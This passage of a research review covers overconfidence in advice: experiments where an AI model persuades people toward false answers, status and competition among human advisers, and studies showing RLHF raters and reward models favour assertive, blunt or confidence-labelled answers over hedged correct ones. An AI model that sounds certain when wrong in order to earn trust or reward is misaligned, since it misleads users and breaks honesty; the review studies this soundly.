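Students without feedback could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 48% if it was false. But students who had resisted several false claims trusted the model no less on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

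Even when people reach that conclusion, they may not act on it. In the first experiment, students rated the model that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and most then took its advice. Sah and colleagues also found that participants without feedback rated confident, accurate advisers as much less credible than participants with feedback did, but moved just as far towards the advisers' estimates. Asking people how much they trust an adviser may therefore underestimate the adviser's influence.

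### AI and human advisers compared

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and had some of them play the adviser, under the same instructions as the model. All 263 people who received advice also received feedback, and the advisers were right on either all or half of the first four questions. Overall, the AI model persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, before either kind of adviser had a track record, the rates were 83% and 50%.

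A perfect record also helped the AI model more than it helped human advisers. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 90% of people if its record was perfect and 55% if it was mixed. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The quality of the explanations may account for this more than people's attitudes to machines do. Human advisers who had been assigned the correct answer made false statements in 35% of their conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One argued that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Someone who hears a bad argument for an answer that turns out to be right may think the adviser was just lucky.

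Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is more easily lost than gained. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had found the same asymmetry with other kinds of advice, and also that advisers' reputations formed quickly. The third AI experiment fits this conclusion less well, because the reliable model persuaded 67% of students who had seen its record and only 38% of those who hadn't. This suggests that a good record can add a lot of trust when the adviser has to overturn a firm belief.

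### Combining the two sets of experiments

Sah and colleagues showed that when people can't check an adviser, accuracy no longer increases the adviser's influence, but confidence does. Jones and colleagues also found that accuracy stopped increasing influence, using AI models that could argue at length. Nobody has shown the effect of confidence in that setting. Doing so would require an experiment that varied both how sure an AI model sounds and whether people learn if it was right. Paid raters who never see the correct answer are in much the same position as the participants without feedback, but their work differs in other ways, and evidence about them has to come from their ratings.

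In the conditions that produced the sharpest contrasts, both teams used advisers who were always right or always wrong. This probably makes feedback look more powerful than it is. Four errors in a row are hard to miss, but a consultant who is right 60% of the time and claims 90% can easily be right about the first two or three forecasts. In the first AI experiment, participants with feedback rated a model that had never been right as much less reliable than one that had been right half the time, but the difference in how often the two models persuaded them could be due to chance. The design also makes it more striking that people without feedback failed to catch the bad adviser, because one who is wrong every time should be the easiest to catch unaided.

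The size of the bluff may matter too. Sah and colleagues' advisers claimed either 95% or 30% confidence, and free feedback exposed the false 95% at once. Price and Stone's extreme adviser overstated by only 15 points and remained popular after 24 outcomes. Sah and colleagues suggest that some overconfidence may go unpunished because people don't notice it.

Most participants were students with little at stake. Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct answers, and a few lottery tickets give participants little reason to investigate an adviser. A furniture maker about to build a factory would surely spend more on checking her consultants, but it is unclear whether she would still check the hesitant one more often. Higher stakes also don't help evaluators who have no way to get feedback.

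### Spotting a bad adviser without feedback

People can sometimes learn which advisers are reliable without seeing the correct answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked participants for the dates of historical events and gave them advice in the form of a year and a range. As Jones and colleagues recount, participants relied more on the better advisers even without feedback, and could have identified them in several ways. A range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser has little idea of the date. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is plainly ignorant, and one who says 1778 may jog the participant's own memory. A choice between two answers offers fewer such clues, and a fluent model can explain away an implausible answer.

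Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied a more general clue, which is how often the adviser agrees with the judge. Their participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, decided which held more, and then heard from one of four virtual advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. If a judge is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

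*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The participants were right about 70% of the time, so they could expect to agree with the better advisers on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy becomes an 8-point difference in agreement, which takes many trials to notice. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people distinguish better advisers from worse ones more easily by giving more weight to agreement on the judgements they are surest of.

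In their first experiment, 46 people met each adviser about 100 times, and half of them received feedback. The better advisers had more influence in both groups, but the evidence was weaker in the group without feedback. That group's explicit ratings of the advisers' competence narrowly missed showing a reliable difference.

The formula also helps to explain why Jones and colleagues' students learned nothing about the model. A judge who is right half the time agrees with any independent adviser half the time, however accurate the adviser is. Jones and colleagues designed their experiments so that students had initially been right about two of the first four questions and the model agreed with them on two. Students therefore couldn't use agreement to judge the model's accuracy. The experiments may underestimate how well people who know something about the subject can judge a model, but the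 design is probably realistic for people who turn to an AI model because they don't know the answer.

Agreement becomes misleading when judge and adviser make the same mistakes, as they might if they read the same newspapers. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied the advisers' accuracy independently of how often they agreed with the participant. People without feedback rated the agreeable advisers as more competent, but they rated accurate and inaccurate advisers about the same. Accuracy still had a small effect on whose advice they followed. A consultant who shares the furniture maker's misconceptions could therefore earn her trust without bluffing.

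In the third experiment, the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but differed in when they agreed. With feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree with them when they were unsure, and the lowest to the one who tended to agree when they were confident. Without feedback, they gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when they were confident, although its lead over the one who tended to agree when they were unsure was too small to rule out chance.

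## Status, competition and exposure in groups and workplaces

The advisers in those experiments had little to gain by sounding sure. Most were invented, and the rest argued for whichever answer the researchers had given them. A consultant in a real firm competes with others for promotions and clients, which could lead him to express more confidence. But colleagues who see him every day for months should find it easier to tell when he is bluffing.

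### How overconfidence earns status

*A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) adds a social explanation for why so many people wrongly believe they are better than others. It argues that overconfidence raises a person's status, meaning the respect and influence that other members of a group grant them. Earlier explanations relied on self-esteem. People like to think well of themselves, and selective attention and memory help them do it.

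In one of their six studies, 242 MBA students marked the historical names, events and books they recognised on a list. Some entries were real, such as the Lusitania and Doctor Faustus, but the researchers had invented others, such as Queen Shaddock and Murphy's Last Ride. Nobody could have known the invented items, so claiming to recognise them showed overconfidence even in students who knew a lot of history. At the end of the semester, the students who had claimed to recognise the most invented items had the highest status in their project groups.

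That result is a correlation, and students who overclaim may differ from their classmates in other ways that win respect. But overconfidence led to higher status in all of the first three studies, which included experiments as well as observation and covered both brief and longer-lasting groups.

The fourth study examined how this happens using a "lens" analysis, a method that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Researchers record people's visible behaviour, then work out which behaviours go with the trait they are studying and which ones observers use to judge it. Overconfident people talked more, used a confident tone, offered more information and answers, and seemed calm and relaxed. Observers took the same behaviours as signs of competence. Overconfident people gave a more convincing impression of ability than people who really had it, and they could do so without making a claim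 that might turn out to be false.

The last two studies asked the reverse question, whether wanting status makes people overconfident. Study 5 measured the desire for status and Study 6 manipulated it, and both supported the idea. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (Mayiwar and colleagues, 2026) repeated Study 5 as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data. The replication succeeded, according to FORRT's replication atlas, a public record of attempts to repeat published studies. People whose desire for status was one standard deviation above average were 0.19 standard deviations above average in overconfidence, or 0.31 with a different measure of the desire for status.

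These associations are modest. If they were simple correlations, desire for status would account for less than 4% of the variation in overconfidence on the original measure and just under 10% on the other. The causal direction is also unclear, since people who overrate themselves may want more status because they think they deserve it. Most importantly, the replication supports the claim that people who want status are more overconfident, but it didn't retest whether overconfidence brings them status. The atlas lists no other replication of the 2012 studies.

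### Competing for clients

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) studied a more direct reward by having advisers sell their advice. In one experiment, the advisers competed with other sellers, and in another, each had a single customer who could buy the advice or decline it. The advisers were overconfident in both experiments, more so when they competed, and their overconfidence helped them sell.

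In an experiment that *New Scientist* described in 2009, buyers earned money by guessing strangers' weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four advisers. They could see how confident each adviser was but not what weight the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers gave narrower and narrower estimates as the game went on. When each buyer had only one adviser, the estimates did not narrow in this way. Buyers did avoid advisers who had been wrong in earlier rounds, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

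Competition could push advisers to overstate their confidence because each needs to seem surer than their rivals. Suppose four consultants each think the furniture maker's demand is 60% likely to rise. If she hires whoever sounds most certain, the one who says 65% gets the job, and next time the others have to say 70%. Unless consultants lose business when they are wrong, their stated confidence can keep rising until it reaches 100%.

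She could end up with an overconfident consultant even if nobody exaggerated. Suppose all the consultants are right 60% of the time and honestly report how sure they feel, but their confidence is normally distributed around 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The surer of two consultants will claim about 66% on average, the surest of four about 70%, and the surest of ten about 75%. So the more consultants she interviews, the more overconfident her favourite is likely to be.

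This example assumes that the consultants are equally good. If they aren't, buyers have good reason to consider confidence, because better consultants should be more confident. In a third study, Radzevick and Moore let the advisers vary in quality and found that competition still led to overconfidence.

Alex Van Zant (2021) studied overconfident advice in *Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)*, using four experiments and a survey of professional advisers. People giving advice expressed more overconfidence than people making the same kind of judgement in private, and they continued to do so after recipients punished them for it. The advice was also more overconfident than the advisers' own private beliefs. Van Zant found that neither self-deception nor a wish to be helpful explained the difference. Advisers inflated their confidence when they knew others would judge their competence and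 when looking competent served their interests.

Van Zant's advisers were therefore faking at least some of their confidence, whereas the MBA students may have sincerely believed they had heard of Queen Shaddock. The finding also suggests that a penalty can fail as an incentive because advisers misjudge what impresses people or care too much about looking competent. Larger penalties might still work, since the punishments in an experiment are small. Dropping advisers who err can also work through selection, by changing who gives the advice.

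### Overconfidence among colleagues

People may also become overconfident just by working with overconfident people. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2021) contrast the !Kung hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, who often play down the size of their kills, with the energy company Enron, whose former employees described a culture of arrogance. They asked whether such differences could arise because people copy the confidence of those around them.

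In an earlier experiment by Paese and Kinnaly (1993), participants took a knowledge test, saw a fictitious peer's answers and how certain the peer claimed to be, and took the test again. Those whose peer was very sure but often wrong became more overconfident. But many participants had copied the peer's answers, so their extra confidence may have been in the peer and not in themselves. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people how they ranked against others, which is a measure of overplacement.

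In six studies, Cheng and colleagues found that overconfidence spread from person to person. Some psychologists have found that assertive behaviour makes other people more submissive, which would suggest that an overconfident colleague makes everyone else more modest. But when Cheng's team randomly paired people to work together, the partners became more alike in how much they overrated their own rank. In a controlled experiment, seeing overconfident peers made people more overconfident. The effect carried over to other tasks, was still present days later, and passed from one person to another through a third. People didn't report noticing it, and they picked up overconfidence only from members of their own group.

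If people absorb overconfidence from colleagues, it can spread through a consulting office even if no client has ever paid for confidence. This complicates the idea that evaluators create overconfidence by rewarding it. Cheng and colleagues describe a study by Glaser, Langer and Weber (2005) in which employees in banking and trading overestimated their knowledge of finance more than students preparing for careers in the same sectors. The employees could have learned overconfidence from one another, or firms could have hired and promoted the most confident people. Age and experience might also explain some of the difference.

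The two processes can also reinforce each other. If clients reward a few senior consultants for overconfidence, junior consultants may copy them without knowing why it is rewarded. Cheng and colleagues worry that such a group will have too few people with realistic or low opinions of themselves to hold the others back from risky decisions.

### When poor performance comes to light

In the 2012 status studies, group members were unlikely to discover how able the others were. If overconfident people lost their status as soon as the truth came out, bluffing would help them only briefly. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) tested this in *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others*. In three studies, they either measured people's natural overconfidence in groups or manipulated how confident someone appeared through tone of voice and posture. They then gave the other group members clear information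 about how well everyone had done. People revealed as overconfident still had at least as much status as those who had judged themselves accurately.

Other experiments had found the reverse. The witnesses in Tenney and colleagues' courtroom transcripts lost credibility when they were confident and wrong. In Tenney and Spellman (2011), evaluators at first preferred job applicants who made stronger claims, but passed them over after learning that they had exaggerated a crucial skill, even though they were as skilled as the other applicants.

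Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, noticed that the witnesses and applicants had expressed confidence in words, while the people in Kennedy and colleagues' 2013 studies had mostly shown it in their manner. Researchers from both sides of the disagreement designed the new tests together. Elizabeth Tenney had led the witness experiments, and Don Moore and Cameron Anderson had worked on the 2013 studies.

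In the first experiment, 444 people recruited online practised guessing emotions from photographs of faces. They then chose one of two men as a partner for a round with a cash prize, in which the partner's score would count as much as their own. Half the participants read what the two men had said about their own practice scores. The confident one said he had done excellently and beaten the vast majority of people, and the cautious one said he had probably scored below average. The other participants watched 30-second videos in which the men talked only about things like where they came from. The confident man spread his arms across the neighbouring chairs, looked up at the interviewer and spoke firmly. The cautious man hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly.

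Participants chose one of the men, learned that both had scored below average, and then chose again. Tenney and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a harder task (guessing ages), with women as the candidates, and with 256 students, some of whom met the candidates in person. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the confident candidate.

| Experiment | Confidence in words: before scores | Confidence in words: after scores | Confidence in manner: before scores | Confidence in manner: after scores |
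|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, guessing emotions | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Men, guessing ages | 59% | 36% | 69% | 66% |
| Women, guessing emotions | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| Men, some met in person | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

Candidates who had stated their confidence lost their lead every time, while those who had shown it in their manner kept nearly all of theirs. The result held in the fourth experiment even though both candidates had average scores, which made the confident one less badly wrong.

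Only the choices people made after the scores came out could be evidence of a bias, because by then everyone knew that the two candidates had done equally badly. Before that, people had a very good reason not to pick the candidate who said that he had probably done worse than average.

Participants also rated on a six-point scale how much they wanted to work with each candidate, and these ratings suggest that the penalty for overconfidence is only part of the explanation. In the first experiment, the rating of the man who had boasted fell from 4.39 to 2.80, and that of the man with the confident posture fell from 4.12 to 2.82. The cautious candidates differed more. The man who had said he probably did badly stayed at 3.19 when this turned out to be true, but the rating of the man who had only looked timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45. The cautious candidates account for about two thirds of the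 difference between words and manner in that experiment, and for even more of it in the experiments with ages and with women. The confident candidates account for most of it only in the fourth experiment.

When people say how confident they are, those who were wrong are exposed, but those who admitted doubt can also get credit if their doubt was justified. A consultant who looks unsure but never says how unsure he is can't get this credit later.

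### Deniability

Tenney and colleagues explain the difference between words and manner by plausible deniability, or how easily someone can later deny having meant something. They use an example from Steven Pinker and colleagues, in which a driver asks a policeman whether there is "some way we can take care of the ticket here". A corrupt officer will understand the offer, but an honest one can't prove it was a bribe. Similarly, a loud voice makes listeners think the speaker is sure, but they can't say whether the speaker was 60% or 95% sure, or of exactly what. They would also find it harder to describe the speaker's tone to a third person than to repeat the speaker's words.

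The detection rate *d* in the break-even rule for bluffing was 1 in these experiments, because everyone learned the scores. A confident manner protected the bluffer by lowering *L*, the penalty for a caught error. Revealing the truth therefore won't deter bluffing by itself if nobody can establish what the bluffer claimed.

Three more experiments tested this explanation. In the first, 462 people chose between the same two men as before and learned their scores. They then read that both men had said "That's what I expected" and denied having been confident. Participants rated each man's believability on a six-point scale. The man who had shown confidence only in his manner was rated 3.63, and the man who had boasted was rated 2.33. The man who had said from the beginning that he had probably done badly was rated highest, at 4.98.

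These ratings show that manner is easier to deny, but not that people overlook misplaced confidence for that reason. People may find a confident manner so attractive that they forgive the misplaced confidence. To separate these possibilities, Tenney and colleagues had participants watch a man silently answer questions on a tablet, either nodding and tapping fluidly or hesitating and moving his head from side to side. Two groups saw the same behaviour, but one believed that he was doing the practice round of the emotion task and the other that he was rating products online.

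After learning the scores, the share of the first group that preferred the confident man fell from 83% to 47%, and the share of the second group fell from 77% to 63%. These results suggest that a confident manner is not irresistible. Tying the man's manner to the task removed his advantage but did not clearly turn it into a disadvantage, because the first group's final choices were close enough to an even split to be due to chance.

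The second group's continued preference has a simpler explanation than deniability. A man who rates products confidently hasn't shown any confidence about guessing emotions, so he has nothing to deny when he turns out to be bad at it. In the last experiment, which addressed this objection, 302 students played managers and watched five-second clips of two advisers announcing decisions, such as adding a product line. One adviser was confident about both decisions, and the other about only one. Some students watched with sound, some without, and some with sound and a written statement of how confident each adviser was. The students then learned that each adviser had been right once and wrong once.

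Students who watched without sound still inferred that the confident adviser was sure of those particular decisions. They rated his confidence in the decisions at 4.91 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 3.31 for the cautious adviser. Yet the confident adviser's lead shrank less among them than among students who had heard him. This supports the deniability explanation, because these students saw him as confident about the task and still held it against him less. The comparison is imperfect because turning off the sound removes the tone of voice and the words themselves, as well as the link between confidence and decision. The contrast between the silent clips and those with a written statement was also of borderline statistical significance.

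It isn't necessarily irrational, either, to keep preferring the confident man after seeing the scores. Ten practice questions are a noisy test, and if people with a confident manner tend to be somewhat more able, that manner is still weak evidence about the next round, whereas a boast about the practice round has been shown to be false. The experiments show that people treat a confident manner differently from a disproved boast, but not how far they are wrong to do so, because the actors' manner was unrelated to their ability.

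Differences in deniability explain most of the conflicts among these results, but not all. Price and Stone's overconfident financial adviser stated his confidence as a percentage, which is very hard to deny later, but he stayed popular, probably because the mismatch with his record was hard to notice. Overconfidence apparently hurts an adviser only when the evaluator learns the outcome, knows what the adviser claimed, and sees that the two don't match. Sah and colleagues' participants could do all three when feedback was free.

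Researchers know less about how long these effects last. Tenney and colleagues' participants saw each candidate for a minute at most, and had to choose between two people who had performed equally. In a real office, the alternative to an overconfident colleague may be someone visibly better. Colleagues also see many outcomes, and may find overconfidence harder to excuse after repeated failures. Kennedy and colleagues' studies are closer to ordinary group work, but none of these experiments followed people through years of failures.

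### An unsure manner and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* that advisers don't have to hide their doubts. In eleven studies, 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches. Some rated the advice and others chose between advisers.

Gaertig and Simmons found, as in earlier research, that people thought less of advisers who said that they were "not sure". But people didn't think less of advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability, or said that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they were more likely to choose the uncertain one. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers benefit from speaking with confidence but not from false certainty.

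An adviser's lack of confidence is easy to confuse with uncertainty in the advice itself, because most experiments vary them together. If a consultant tells a furniture maker, "I'm not sure, but I think demand will rise," he is expressing doubt about his own judgment, and she may reasonably wonder whether he has done his homework. "There is a 60% chance that demand will rise" describes uncertainty about demand. He can say it firmly, and it may even suggest that he has studied the question closely enough to put a number on it.

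The main qualification to the idea that evaluators punish honesty about uncertainty is that at least part of what they punish is a lack of assurance, which a calibrated adviser can avoid. This also casts doubt on the belief behind Van Zant's results, that exaggeration is the way to look competent, and it fits Tenney and colleagues' ratings, in which candidates who had stated their doubts did well once the scores were known. An honest consultant may do best to state his uncertainty in numbers and present them confidently.

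Gaertig and Simmons tested uncertain advice and not abstention, so their results don't imply that people would welcome a plain "I don't know". Their participants also knew that they were forecasting uncertain events, whereas someone who asks a doctor what is wrong, or a lawyer what a contract means, may expect a definite answer and take "60%" as a sign of ignorance. Radzevick and Moore's buyers favoured the more confident of several competing sellers. This is consistent with Gaertig and Simmons's results, because buyers who can see how sure each seller is, but not what the seller recommends, have little else to judge by. Many clients choosing between consultants are in the same position.

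A bluffer can speak with great assurance while saying nothing definite. This brings the benefits of confidence and leaves nothing to check. Forecasting tournaments prevent it by requiring a number for every question.

### Careers and fame

Nearly all the evidence from real careers is correlational. The best comes from stock analysts, whose forecasts of company earnings are public and can be checked within months, so their evaluators are unusually close to ground truth. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik compared the forecasts of about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000 with the analysts' later moves between brokerage houses.

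Stock analysts with more accurate forecasts were more likely to move up to a prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were more optimistic than the consensus also had better careers. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering shares that their own firm had underwritten (helped sell to investors), and during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

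The first result counts against the view that workplaces generally reward confidence over accuracy, and it suggests that accuracy matters when outcomes are public and prompt. The second result reflects what employers want more than what they can find out. A brokerage house can look up its analysts' errors at any time, but optimistic forecasts help it sell shares. Making errors easier to check won't help if the evaluator profits from them. Optimism also differs from confidence, since an analyst can expect high earnings while being quite unsure of them. Hong and Kubik couldn't assign optimism at random, so optimistic analysts may have had other qualities that employers valued, such as good relations with the companies they covered.

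Political commentators' predictions are much harder to check against the truth. They are often vague and take years to resolve, and people rarely go back to check them. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. The experts the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their less famous colleagues and, if anything, less accurate.

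This is what one would expect if audiences and producers reward confidence and can't see accuracy, but there are other possible explanations. Experts with one big idea that they apply to everything did worse in Tetlock's study, and they may make livelier guests for reasons that have little to do with confidence. Fame could also cause overconfidence, because people who keep hearing that their opinion matters may start to trust it more. Journalists also ask famous experts about dramatic possibilities, which are hard to predict. The correlation is consistent with all of these explanations, but it does show that years of public exposure did not remove overconfident experts. Experiments on accountability can test whether making people answer for their judgements would do better.

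In *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale* (2026), Shane Littrell had office workers rate the business savvy of real statements by business leaders and meaningless sentences that imitated corporate speech. The meaningless sentences are an extreme case of deniability, since a speaker who asserts nothing can't turn out to be wrong. Workers who were more impressed by them tended to rate their own supervisors as more charismatic and visionary. On average, they did worse on tests of analytic thinking and a test of workplace decision-making.

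If these workers later choose who gets promoted, people who speak confidently but say little of substance might do well under them, but Littrell didn't test that. His participants' opinions of their supervisors are not evidence that the supervisors talked nonsense or got their jobs by doing so. Satisfied employees may think well of both their bosses and the way bosses talk, and Littrell did find that the more receptive workers were more satisfied with their jobs.

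## How raters' preference for assertive answers enters reward models

People who rate AI answers for RLHF seldom learn whether an answer was correct, like the participants in Sah and colleagues' study who received no feedback. A preference for assertive answers can affect training only if raters show it in their ratings and the reward model learns it.

### Assertive errors and ordinary raters

The claim that assertive answers mislead raters originated in studies from 2023 and 2024 of models that developers have since replaced. In the first, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) began by examining what a single quality score measures. Crowdworkers checked 900 texts, such as news summaries and product descriptions, for ten kinds of error, and others gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while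 factual errors lowered it much less.

The crowdworkers' error reports also depended on their general impression of a text. To test the crowdworkers' attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but no less true, yet the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it.

In the main experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either assertively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error, to estimate how many the crowdworkers had missed. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, missing the most in assertive texts and the fewest in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone,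 while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore left refusals out, and their conclusions hardly changed. However, they supplied the careful annotations themselves, knowing what they were testing, which remains a weakness. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and how highly raters scored it, but this is weak evidence that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may simply sound more assertive.

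### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in four public datasets of the kind developers use to train reward models. Each dataset pairs chosen texts with rejected ones. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure" appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones. Hedges such as "maybe" appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Texts with a hedge were therefore chosen about 47% of the time, and texts with an expression of certainty about 48%.

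The raters preferred plain statements, had a small bias against hedges, and didn't reward people or models for saying they were certain. But readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard questions about capital cities. The participants were willing to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time, whether it began with an expression of certainty or was stated plainly. If it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

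Raters who marked down hedged texts in the datasets may partly have been marking down mistakes. Writers hedge when they know less, so hedged texts are probably worse on average. In the same study, language models' answers to multiple-choice questions were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% of the time when they hedged. Hosking and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a bias toward assertive wording because they varied the tone deliberately.

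### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations also make an answer sound authoritative, and users can often check them with a click. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who compared answers by two anonymous models with web search. They estimated how differences between the answers predicted the votes. Users favoured answers with more citations (coefficient 0.21) and longer answers (0.33), where 0 would mean that the feature made no difference.

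Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page it cited. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users apparently rewarded citations almost regardless of relevance, which suggests that people may not check them even when checking is easy. The researchers stress that the analysis is purely correlational. Answers with many citations may also be more thorough, and users may have voted for the thoroughness.

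Raters may still care about truth. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed a dataset in which 1,396 people said what they wanted from AI answers and then rated 29,347 of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave being "factual and informative" an average importance of 89, just below helpfulness. Yet features that weren't in the survey, including length, formatting and the language of refusal, predicted ratings at least as well as text measures designed to match the stated priorities. People who cared more about an attribute did favour models that other participants *perceived* as strong on it. Raters may well be rewarding what seems accurate to them, which becomes a problem when an answer's style affects how accurate it seems.

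### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random errors, which point in different directions and tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct an error that most raters share.

Suppose raters choose between a right answer and a wrong one. When both have the same tone, each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the right one. When the right answer is hedged and the wrong one is blunt, that chance falls to 40% because the raters all prefer blunt answers. The table shows how often the majority is right.

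| Number of raters | Both answers in the same tone | Right answer hedged, wrong answer blunt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When raters share a bias, adding more of them can make the majority more reliably wrong. Averaging their scores instead of counting votes doesn't remove the bias. If each rating is the sum of the answer's quality, a shared bias *b* and an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* ratings has a random error of σ/√*n*, but the bias is still *b*. Agreement between raters doesn't prove accuracy, since they can share errors, as the students in Wen and colleagues' study did.

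A reward model averages out some errors in human choices because it learns from thousands of comparisons at once. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how much error it can absorb by reversing some of the choices in a training set. Reversing a random 10% lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but it also shrank the gaps between the scores of good and bad answers. Reversing the 30% of choices that were closest destroyed nearly all the useful signal, while reversing the clearest 30% did far less damage.

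Raters' shared preference for assertiveness probably does most of its harm on close calls, since a rater who can easily see that an answer is wrong doesn't need to rely on its tone. But Wu reversed every close call in the chosen group, whereas a real bias would reverse only some of them.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose the bias. In another experiment, Wu had 50 people pick the better of two AI answers, then sometimes swapped in the one they had rejected before asking them to justify their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected answer.

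### What reward models learn

A reward model can amplify a small bias in the ratings. Zhou and colleagues tested an open-source reward model trained on the four datasets they had examined. On average, it scored plain answers 4.03, answers that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people and reward models choose between pairs of answers written to differ mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. On average, the feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. The training data may partly explain this difference. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, the original annotators had chosen the one with jargon 54% of the time, and the reward models seem to have turned this slight preference into a strong one.

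Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that reward models often scored vague answers above specific ones, although people didn't share this preference. They suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. The finding complicates the idea that reward models favour the answers that commit most firmly, though an answer can be both vague and assertive.

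Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer to the other, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9". Some comparisons paired two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. In others, the preferred answer had the low confidence and the rejected answer had the high one. The table gives results for three models.

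| Model | High confidence wins, same preferred answer | High confidence wins, same rejected answer | Preferred answer wins, no confidence stated | Preferred answer wins with low confidence against high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% | 92% | 41% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 97% | 94% | 83% | 48% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 60% | 59% | 75% | 64% |

Adding a single number to the end of an answer was enough to remove most of the first two models' ability to recognise the better answer. Tulu-2-DPO, which is a language model trained directly on preferences but can also serve as a reward model, had a much weaker bias. The strength of the bias therefore depends on the model and its training.

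More recent reward models also penalise hedged wording. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. It compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four sets of questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, wrong answers generally scored higher without the hedge. The exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which favoured the hedged version 63% of the time on one set.

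Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the model scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time.

### Whether a penalty for hedging is reasonable

A reward model should arguably score a hedged answer lower, even when it is correct. Someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania and hears "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" still has to look it up. Fein and colleagues accept this. In their ideal ranking, every right answer comes above every wrong one, with blunt answers first among the right ones and hedged answers first among the wrong ones.

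Zhou and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of a hedge's value. In their game, players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. If people rely on 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones, a hedge lowers their average score by 0.8 points when the answer is right and raises it by 0.8 when the answer is wrong. Hedging then helps whenever the answer is less than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake loses *L* points instead of one, hedging helps when that probability is below *L*/(1 + *L*), which is also the consultant's threshold for abstaining when the client catches every error.

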